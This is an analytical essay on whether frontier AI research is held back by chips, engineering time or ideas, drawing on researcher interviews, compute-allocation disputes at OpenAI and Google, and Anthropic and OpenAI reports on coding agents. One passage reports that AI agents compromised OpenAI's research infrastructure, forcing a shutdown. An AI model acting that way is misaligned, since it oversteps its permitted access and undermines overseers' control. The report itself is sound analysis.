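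Douglas had changed employer and field by the 2025 interview, and Patel asked him a different question, so the interviews don't show that he changed his mind or that people had replaced chips as the bottleneck. "We need more chips" is a natural answer to the 2024 question, about what ten times the chips would do, but a strange answer to the 2025 question, about why agents can't do taxes. Nobody asked him in 2025 how much faster Anthropic would go with ten times the compute.

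His new field may also have had more room than pre-training to use chips the company already owned. Douglas said reinforcement learning was exciting that year because laboratories could dramatically increase the compute they used for it. When a method is new and uses little compute, the people who know how to scale it up may well be scarcer than the chips. This would change as the method grew. In November 2025, Sutskever said, citing posts he had seen on Twitter, that companies were by then using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

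Two other remarks in the May 2025 interview are easy to misread as evidence about experiments. Douglas thought it highly likely that the industry would be short of chips for inference in 2027 and 2028, but he meant chips for running AI workers throughout the economy. The other remark was Patel's and came during a discussion of Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher known for designing model architectures. Douglas said that only about 5% of Shazeer's ideas work and that he succeeds by trying so many. An AI system that could carry out Shazeer's ideas would therefore be very valuable even without his intuition, because it would be like having Shazeer at 100 times the speed. Patel then said that compute was the bottleneck anyway, so Shazeer could not try everything. Neither guest took this up, and Bricken went on to argue that models were already better at forming and testing hypotheses than Patel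 assumed.

Patel's objection is still good. At a success rate of 5%, Shazeer needs 20 attempts on average for one success. Someone who implemented his ideas 100 times as fast could produce 100 times as many successes only if they also had enough chips to run 100 times as many experiments, or if the experiments could be much smaller.

### Many small experiments and a few large ones

Shazeer discussed this himself in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, released in February 2025. Dean was Google's chief scientist, Shazeer was a co-inventor of the transformer, and they were two of Gemini's three co-leads. The conversation probably dates from December 2024, because Dean mentioned that NeurIPS, an AI conference held each December, had taken place the week before.

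Patel asked what their work would be like if they had huge numbers of AI workers. Shazeer thought it might be much like their existing work, because Google already had many brilliant researchers and struggled to get them working together. He thought more workers would help most with problems that need a lot of exploration. He said that even a brilliant researcher's idea has about a 2% chance of working, even if it seems certain to succeed, so a laboratory needs to try hundreds or thousands of ideas. He added that "we have plenty of compute", since a leading laboratory had perhaps a million times as much as it took to train the first transformer.

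That last comparison is with 2017, so it doesn't contradict Douglas. Gemini's teams could have had a million times as many chips as the inventors of the first transformer and still have worked five times as fast with ten times more. Shazeer's point was that this was enough compute to try many ideas if researchers tried them at a small scale. But everyone seemed to want to run their experiment at maximum scale, which he thought was "a human problem".

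Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas on a version of the problem a thousandth of the size, then scaling up the promising ones. This would still take a lot of chips. If "size" refers to compute, the small tests alone would use as much compute as 100 full-size tests. They would also take an enormous amount of human work unless AI systems did most of it, as Dean hoped they would.

Dean said Google's researchers were already searching through ideas by hand. They tested many ideas at small scale, tried those that worked at medium and then large scale, and combined the ones that still worked in the recipe for the final model. He imagined doing this 100 times faster, with researchers gently steering an automated search instead of "hand-babysitting lots of experiments". He also thought work on new algorithms could move fast on existing chips. Both comments suggest he thought people's time limited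 small experiments more than compute did.

Shazeer made an exception for experiments at the largest scale, which he said would not speed up because a company runs so few that each is a sample of one. All the company can do, he said, is put brilliant people in a room to work out why the model is or isn't working. Dean's answer was more and better hardware, and Shazeer agreed. Between them, they thought the largest experiments were short of both chips and people who can interpret the results.

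These answers are more optimistic about research with abundant labour than most of those Forethought collected. Dean and Shazeer also thought large experiments would hold a laboratory back, but they expected a great deal from small ones.

Dean also described how engineering time limits the supply of chips. Designing a new chip took Google 12 to 18 months and about 150 people, and manufacturing took another three to five months. He hoped that a few people using an automated search could design one much faster. A laboratory's shortage of compute is therefore partly the result of how long engineers took to design its chips a few years earlier, and a tool that speeds up engineers could eventually ease it. Such a tool wouldn't help much if factories or electricity were the limit, and it would help only companies that design their own chips.

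The evidence about pre-training at Anthropic is weaker. Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025) is an interview with Nick Joseph, who leads that work. An automatically generated page of quotations from it includes the remarks that people don't realise how "chip-limited" AI research is, and that very few people understand the whole system, from how a model learns down to how the bytes move between machines. The page does not identify the speakers and has obvious transcription errors, such as "clouds" for "Claude". Joseph probably made both remarks, but they need checking against the recording. If he did, he thought pre-training was short of both chips and a rare kind of engineer, whom a company could not replace with several ordinary ones.

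### Whether good ideas are scarce

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the best-known advocate of the view that AI research is short of ideas. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that research has several bottlenecks, including ideas and the ability to bring them to life, "which might be compute but also engineering". CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* simplified this in its headline, which gave AI's bottleneck as "ideas, not compute".

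He said that in the 1990s, some researchers had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly, so compute was the bottleneck. From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many different things. Then, until 2025, companies learned that training larger models on more data reliably made them better, and they all started doing that. By 2025 they had a huge amount of compute, and there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He expected researchers to go back to trying many different things, but with much bigger computers.

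Sutskever supported this with examples of important discoveries that needed little compute. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the boom in neural networks, took two GPUs. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs of the time, which he thought was equivalent to about two of today's. He also doubted that the work behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was especially compute-heavy.

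These examples show that demonstrating an important idea can take little compute, but they leave out the compute used to find it. The figure of 64 GPUs is for the largest single experiment in a successful paper, and excludes the team's other experiments and the many ideas that failed elsewhere. If one idea in 20 works, as Douglas said of Shazeer's, a laboratory also has to spend compute on the 19 that fail. The examples also come from ideas that became famous, and an idea that works only at large scale was unlikely to become famous before anyone had enough compute to test it.

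Patel raised a related objection. He said the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, with fewer chips than its competitors, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had more compute for research than people assumed. Its competitors had raised far more than its $3 billion, he said, but they needed much of their compute to serve customers and had to divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever said the important thing was how a company used its compute.

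Sutskever argued that SSI had enough chips to test its ideas, but he did not explain how to pick the right idea out of 50. He added that someone doing something different does not need the largest possible scale to prove that it works. But he accepted that having much more compute helps a company that wants to build the best possible system, especially when its competitors are using the same methods.

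Other researchers say that they have more ideas than they can use. Douglas and Bricken both said so in 2024, and Bricken said it again in 2025. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, gave an example in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. The preview version of o1 could not use tools, while o3, about six months later, could use them in the middle of its reasoning. McGrew said that OpenAI already knew it wanted this when it was training o1, and he used the example to show how much easy progress remained. The delay evidently didn't come from a lack of ideas, but the example doesn't show whether it came from a shortage of chips, a shortage of engineers or the order in which OpenAI chose to do things.

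These speakers probably mean different things by "ideas". McGrew and Bricken were talking about obvious next steps within methods that already work. Sutskever was looking for a different way of training models, because he thinks present models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. A laboratory can have years' worth of obvious next steps and no idea how to fix this weakness. Faster coding and more chips both help with the obvious steps, but they help with a new method only once somebody has thought of something to try.

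### The disagreement that remains

The table sorts the main answers by the three questions in the opening section.

| Speaker and date | Work at the time | Question answered | Limit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, March 2024 | Gemini, Google | What takes up the day | Choosing ideas and working out why they fail |
| Douglas, March 2024 | Gemini, Google | What limits the programme | Compute and taste, more than engineering |
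| Bricken, March 2024 | Interpretability, Anthropic | What the team would ask for | Engineers |
| Dean, February 2025 | Chief scientist, Google | What would limit Google if AI did the exploring | Hardware, for the largest experiments |
| Shazeer, February 2025 | Co-lead of Gemini, Google | What would limit Google if AI did the exploring | The few largest experiments, and people to interpret them |
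| Douglas, May 2025 | Reinforcement learning, Anthropic | What limits the company | Time and skilled people |
| Bricken, May 2025 | Interpretability, Anthropic | What the team would ask for | People to take on projects |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Founder, SSI | What limits the whole field | Ideas, as well as compute and engineering |

Nobody in the table says that either chips or engineering time is the only limit. The two people who said most clearly that they needed more people were talking about interpretability and about products nobody had yet had time to work on. Those who stressed chips were mostly talking about pre-training or the largest experiments. Most of the answers are therefore compatible, since one laboratory could be in all of these situations at once.

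Researchers still disagree about how far to trust small experiments. Douglas thought laboratories had to keep training large models partly to learn from them, because a team that works only at small scale may follow a line of research that stops working when the models get bigger. Shazeer thought researchers were too fond of large experiments. Sutskever thought experiments far below the largest scale could show that a new method works. All three know that some results hold at larger scales and some do not. They disagree about how often results hold, and none of them gave a figure.

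How far a laboratory can trust its small tests makes a large difference to how many chips it needs. Dean's 100,000 small tests use as much compute as 100 full-size ones. If 2% of the ideas pass, which is Shazeer's figure for how often a brilliant idea works, testing the remaining 2,000 at full size would use 20 times as much compute as all the small tests together. Laboratories avoid most of that computing by testing at medium scale first and by putting several changes into one large run, as Dean described, but they can do so only as far as they trust the smaller results. If coding agents let a laboratory screen ten times as many ideas, 20,000 would pass. A laboratory that trusted its small tests could choose the best of these and make much faster progress. Otherwise, it would need chips for ten times as many large experiments.

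## Queues, quotas and disputes over compute inside the laboratories

Senior managers divide a company's compute among broad research areas, whose heads divide their shares among teams and projects. A researcher then submits a job to a scheduler, software that ranks jobs and decides which runs next. The job may start at once, wait in the experiment queue, or start and then lose its chips to a higher-ranked job.

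### How chips reach a researcher

In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a December episode of the Core Memory podcast, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a list of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. OpenAI then allocates compute according to the ranking, partly to show staff what the priorities are. Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects that OpenAI couldn't fund for the time being, and that people were very creative in making "backroom deals" for GPUs. He put the research staff at about 500, which is fewer than two people per project, so OpenAI's researchers were spread thinly as well as its chips.

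By June 2026, OpenAI's leaders were directing more of its compute. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), an interview for the Latent Space podcast, Chen said he wanted to give large amounts of compute to three to five big bets from each research organisation, such as the one for pre-training. Managers could adjust the amounts he prescribed and also had flexible pools to divide as they liked. He used each round of allocation to check whether compute and people were going to the most important work.

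Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that OpenAI was then setting compute budgets every quarter, and that teams with new projects could apply between budgets for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute.

*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026), from Ai2, a research institute that builds open models, describes the institute's own scheduler in detail. Ai2 is not a frontier company, but its researchers also train large models. About 150 of them share thousands of high-end GPUs, and at any moment they are requesting two to three times as many as there are.

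Ai2's old scheduler ranked jobs by priority. Researchers could protect a job from preemption, which is when the scheduler stops a running job to make room for another. Each team could use only a limited number of GPUs for protected jobs, but unprotected jobs could run on any idle GPUs. Researchers worked around these rules by marking more and more jobs as high priority, until only high-priority jobs ran. Some also "squatted" on GPUs by running jobs that did nothing, so that they would have GPUs when they needed them.

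The squatters held on to GPUs because they could not start a debugging job fast enough to work on a problem while they were still thinking about it. A chip shortage can use up engineering time in this way. If a method needs five rounds of debugging, as one of Owen's interviewees expected, and each round waits two hours for a GPU, the queue adds ten hours, which the researcher may well remember as debugging time. Ai2's on-call engineers also lost time, spending most of their hours on support requests in negotiation with the owners of protected jobs running on machines that needed repair.

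Ai2 first tried to control priorities more tightly, then gave important projects their own GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever their owners had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited. Under its new system, managers divide GPU time instead of GPUs, first among projects and then among individual researchers. The scheduler uses these budgets to rank jobs as they arrive.

### How much a queue can prove

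Ai2's queue shows that researchers who pay nothing for GPU time want more of it than is available. Neither the queue nor the backlog of tasks that one of Forethought's interviewees described in 2024 shows how much faster research would go with more GPU time. Ai2's own rules caused part of its shortage, because they let idle jobs hold GPUs that nobody else could then use.

The value of extra chips depends on how valuable the waiting projects are, not just on how many there are. Suppose a laboratory has 300 projects of equal size and chips for 100. If the projects are all equally valuable, tripling the chips would triple the value produced. But suppose the second-best project is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. If the managers rank the projects correctly, the 100 they choose account for 83% of the total value, and tripling the chips adds only 21% to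 what the laboratory already produces.

This assumes that managers can tell which projects are best. If they chose 100 at random, they would get a third of the total value on average, and tripling the chips would triple what they get. So the better the managers' research taste, the less the laboratory gains from running everything in the queue. Chen presumably thinks his rankings are better than random, or he wouldn't spend so much effort on them. If he is right, the projects he refuses are worth less on average than those he funds, though they may still be worth a good deal.

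Engineers can also relieve a shortage of chips. Chen told Core Memory that much of the work of building a big model consists of small optimisations, such as making kernels (the programs that run on the chips) a little faster. He said that without this work, OpenAI couldn't scale to the number of GPUs it uses. A company with a long queue for chips may therefore still gain a lot from more engineering time.

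### The 20% promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. The company publicly promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

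About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said it got far less in the quarterly budgets and that executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

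The promise was ambiguous, and one source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% by May 2024. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have provided under 2% by then and still been on schedule. But the refused requests and the end of the team make it hard to believe that OpenAI planned to provide the rest later.

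Leike complained publicly when he left in May 2024, writing in posts that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they were grateful to him and that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. In Kahn's account of the reply, they did not dispute the shortage or mention the 20%.

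A lack of compute seems to have limited OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team published experiments in December 2023 on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The shortage came more from OpenAI's priorities than from its total supply of chips, so doubling that supply might have done little for the team if executives had given the new chips to others. Five sources said that the team's access got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then stopped coming to work, because no other member had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the problems had existed from the start.

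### Refused requests at OpenAI

A similar dispute became public in February 2026 in a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that those who worked on anything other than language models often received nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Too small a grant can be worse than none, because the project uses computing time without getting an answer.

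Chen rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. Two months earlier, he had told Core Memory that more compute went to exploration than to training the released model, which fits Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024. Both sides could be right, since most of the compute could go to long-term research even if almost all of that research is about language models.

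Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused him more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing kind of model was more promising. If so, Pachocki might have refused the request even if OpenAI had had spare chips.

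Brockman has made the strongest claims about how the shortage affects productivity. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, given when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, he said that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that every team had people whose productivity was "directly tied" to how much compute they had. He called the conversations about allocation the most intense inside the company. A queue for chips does not by itself show that more chips would increase output, and Brockman gave no figures for the effect. He was also answering a question about whether OpenAI had been right to commit so much money to data centres.

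OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune its projects (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). In the same interview, he said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". On engineering time, he said that a month before a deadline for OpenAI's own chip, engineers had one of the company's models look for improvements to the design. Some of the improvements it found were already on the engineers' list, but he said they would never have got to them.

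### A cut allocation at Google

The Wall Street Journal described disputes over compute at Google on 9 October 2026, in an article that ran in Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

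The Journal's reporters present the note as fact, without saying how they learned of it. They attribute two other claims to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". One is that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal allocation process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. The other is that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has been frustrated by how little compute goes to long-term research.

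The order of events doesn't prove that Shazeer left because of the cut. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) dates his announcement to the middle of June, in a week when several prominent researchers changed laboratories. In a public statement quoted by Quartz (2026), he called leaving a difficult decision and praised both companies, but didn't mention compute. Employees quoted in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) gave other reasons for that year's departures from DeepMind: rivals were offering a lot of money, staff were frustrated at being behind, and some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They were describing departures in general, so their accounts don't show why Shazeer left.

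Shazeer's earlier remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast about having plenty of compute was about Google as a whole, so one team could still have been short. The cut to his team's compute also gave another project more chips, so the note doesn't show whether Gemini's research became slower or faster overall.

One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the usual response is a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google had reason to try this in 2026, because its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates. Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding abilities, and none blamed a shortage of chips. Another engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks "because there is so much to do", which suggests that people's time was also scarce at Google.

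### Chips for customers

In the spring of 2026, the most visible shortage was of chips to serve customers. Another Wall Street Journal article, published in Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, described how coding agents had pushed up demand. Customers' use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface rose from 6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March.

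Anthropic's equivalent service was available for 98.95% of the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual commitment of 99.99% would have allowed 13 minutes. In late March the company also limited customers' usage at peak times. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that GitHub and Windsurf, which sell coding tools, also introduced limits.

None of this shows that researchers had fewer chips. A company can protect its research and let customers wait, or take chips from research to keep its service running, and the accounts of Anthropic's outages don't establish which Anthropic did. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free compute, but it meant to use that compute for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke of "very tough trades" over things the company was not pursuing for lack of compute,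 but she didn't say whether she meant research or products. Brockman was similarly broad in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which Versolexis transcribed. He said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

In a video around the end of 2025, Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard for OpenAI to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Gizmodo read the video partly as a justification for the company's spending on data centres, so Brockman had a motive to stress the shortage. Still, his explanation is plausible, because many of the same chips can run products or research. Newer laboratories without products can use most of their compute for research, though Fortune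 (2026) notes that they may have trouble getting enough GPUs.

A company's purchases are better evidence than its internal queues that extra compute is worth having, because the company has to pay for what it buys. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. It also asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided against it for the time being, people familiar with the talks told the Journal. The Journal traced Anthropic's shortage to the success of Claude Code, whose customers pay for what they use, so the price of the lease is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would pay for more experiments.

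## Company surveys and reports since AI began writing most of the code

If engineering time had been the main limit on AI research, coding agents should have sped up progress a great deal by now, and researchers should be complaining about limits other than coding. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures that help test this. Each company chose what to count, and they define similar-sounding measures differently. Outsiders have had little chance to check the figures, apart from METR's investigation of Anthropic.

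### What Anthropic's staff think they gain

In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how its model, Claude, had changed their work. It also held 53 interviews and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the study. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and put their productivity gain at 50%, up from 20%.

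Some of the gain was extra work. About 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they would otherwise have skipped. That is roughly a sixth of all their work, if this percentage and the share of work done with Claude are based on the same hours. Another 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were minor fixes that people usually put off, such as tidying code to make it easier to maintain. These fixes may save time later, but putting them off had delayed few experiments.

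By March 2026, staff estimated much larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, describes a poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as with no AI. The question asked about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work they would not have done without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In October 2026, staff with the best internal model gave METR an even higher estimate, 12 times.

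These surveys don't form a single trend because they sampled different groups. The 2025 sample included engineers from the whole company, the March poll covered only research teams, and the October estimate came from people with access to one model. Still, the estimates rose from 1.5 times to 4 times and then 12 times in little more than a year, and differences in sampling are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

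Survey answers also depend on what people mean by being more productive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, most of them outside the big AI companies, and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Gains in value and speed can differ a lot. For example, a researcher may spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her days by hand. But if she would never have spent days on it, the dashboard was probably worth much less to her than days of her usual work.

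Anthropic also used a staff survey to assess risk in its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) points to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A model that cannot replace any single researcher may still make all of them much faster, so asking staff whether it can do a colleague's job does not measure how much it helps.

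### How much of the work Claude does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Company leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. That figure may be more relevant to research, because researchers often write code for one experiment and never merge it.

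The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In the introduction to its report, Anthropic gives the same multiple against a baseline of 2021 to 2025, although output per engineer had already begun to rise in 2025.

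Two of Anthropic's examples show how differently the same kind of help can affect research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them, and the main benefit presumably went to people who use the interface. In the other example, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. By these estimates, this saved much less labour than the 800 fixes, but it may have done more for research, because chips do nothing useful while the jobs on them keep crashing.

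In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of AI's share of its research. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and led or collaborated on more than 90%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI proposed along with its list of research tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it. None of the work had reached level 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement.

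Press accounts differ slightly on the starting point. Mint reports less than 1% in February, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% in March, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports none in February. The rise is steep in all three. The precision of the 26% figure depends on judgment, though. Anthropic derived it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Epoch AI called its own ratings on the same scale "quite subjective".

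The share of the work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, people's part of the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be much larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, but the index doesn't include how much time that help saves.

### What OpenAI's researchers no longer ask for

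OpenAI published a similar account in September 2026, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

The intern needs a good deal of supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI didn't publish how long these interventions took. If someone had to spend an hour debugging rather than write a one-sentence correction, they would lose a good part of the time the agent saved.

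The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. For each day a person in the research organisation worked, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour working days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The figure may overstate even the amount of work, because it measures how long agents run. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug and keeps one answer, the time of all four is counted.

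OpenAI's best evidence that engineering got easier is that its researchers asked colleagues for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments didn't work. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and went back to improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that the questions moved to. This evidence is more convincing than a survey because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimates. It also suggests that the colleagues who used to help saved time, a gain that individual researchers could easily overlook.

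Anthropic's staff noticed the same change, though not all of them welcomed it. One employee said work there used to run on small favours, such as helping somebody get a script running, and felt that each question they asked Claude was a lost chance to work with a person. Another had not written any code for about five months.

The complaints changed, as they should have if engineering time was an important limit. It is less clear how much more research got done. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over the period. Faster coding or more chips could have produced the extra experiments, and most likely both were necessary. The experiments may also have become smaller, because OpenAI reports only their number,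 not their size.

### A week when chips changed hands

OpenAI's safety restrictions on its new model, Astra, accidentally tested whether researchers had work waiting for chips. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

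These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total GPU use in those workloads fell by only about 2%. So researchers found other uses for almost all the freed chips within a week. If they had been short of finished code, many of those chips would have sat idle while it was being written. Either the other experiments were already in the queue, or agents had made it quick to prepare them. This is good evidence that chips were scarce, but not that the replacement experiments were as valuable as the lost ones.

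For a while in July, OpenAI was shorter of working infrastructure than of chips, though the reverse seems to have been true in August. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. Reinforcement learning then used much less compute while teams rebuilt their workflows under new restrictions. Part of the drop came from a deliberate two-week pause on the latest models, so the drop doesn't measure how long the rebuilding took.

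### From eight times the code to a quarter more progress

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect research to speed up less than coding does. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law. The hypothetical ten-day cycle illustrates the law for one researcher, but a company also loses some of the gain at other steps.

Suppose a laboratory's engineers merge eight times as much code as before. Much of it is needlessly long or will soon be replaced, so they finish only four times as much work. A quarter of that work is tasks they would previously have skipped, which are worth a quarter as much as the rest. The total value of their work is then 3.25 times what it was before.

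Next, suppose people's work used to take half the time between an idea and its result, and waiting for chips and running experiments took the other half. Research then goes 1.53 times as fast. Finally, suppose only half of the yearly improvement in models came from research and the other half came from larger training runs, which grow at the same rate as before. The models then improve 1.26 times as fast.

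| Stage (all figures invented) | Gain | Reason the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 8 times | |
| Work finished | 4 times | Some of the code is padding or soon replaced |
| Value of the work | 3.25 times | Some tasks were not worth doing before |
| Speed of research | 1.53 times | Experiments take as long as they did |
| Improvement in models | 1.26 times | Training runs grow no faster |

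The result depends heavily on what share of the time people's work used to take up. If that share was 90% instead of half, research would go 2.65 times as fast and the models would improve 1.83 times as fast. That is a large acceleration, but still less than a quarter of the gain in code.

The example assumes that the laboratory does one experiment after another, not several at once.

### Review, judgment and chips

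Anthropic says code review is already a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now checks proposed changes before anyone can merge them. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's website for using the model. That is impressive given that strong engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

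The bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it, which also takes engineers' time. The shortage of reviewers therefore supports the view that engineering time is the main limit more than the view that compute is. The shortage may not last, since better automated review could end it as quickly as coding agents created it. Experimental code may also need less review than code that customers depend on, in which case the shortage delays products more than research.

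Anthropic also says its staff have far more ideas, tools and new projects than they can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important. The company thinks people are still better than Claude at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic tested part of this using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's next step. The judge preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the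 time.

Those results suggest that Claude could help researchers avoid some mistakes but would often make good decisions worse if it took over. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing what a team should work on for six months.

Agents did better on a whole project with a clear measure of success. Anthropic asked them to work on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. Making the result useful would require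 more experiments at that size, which would take a lot more compute.

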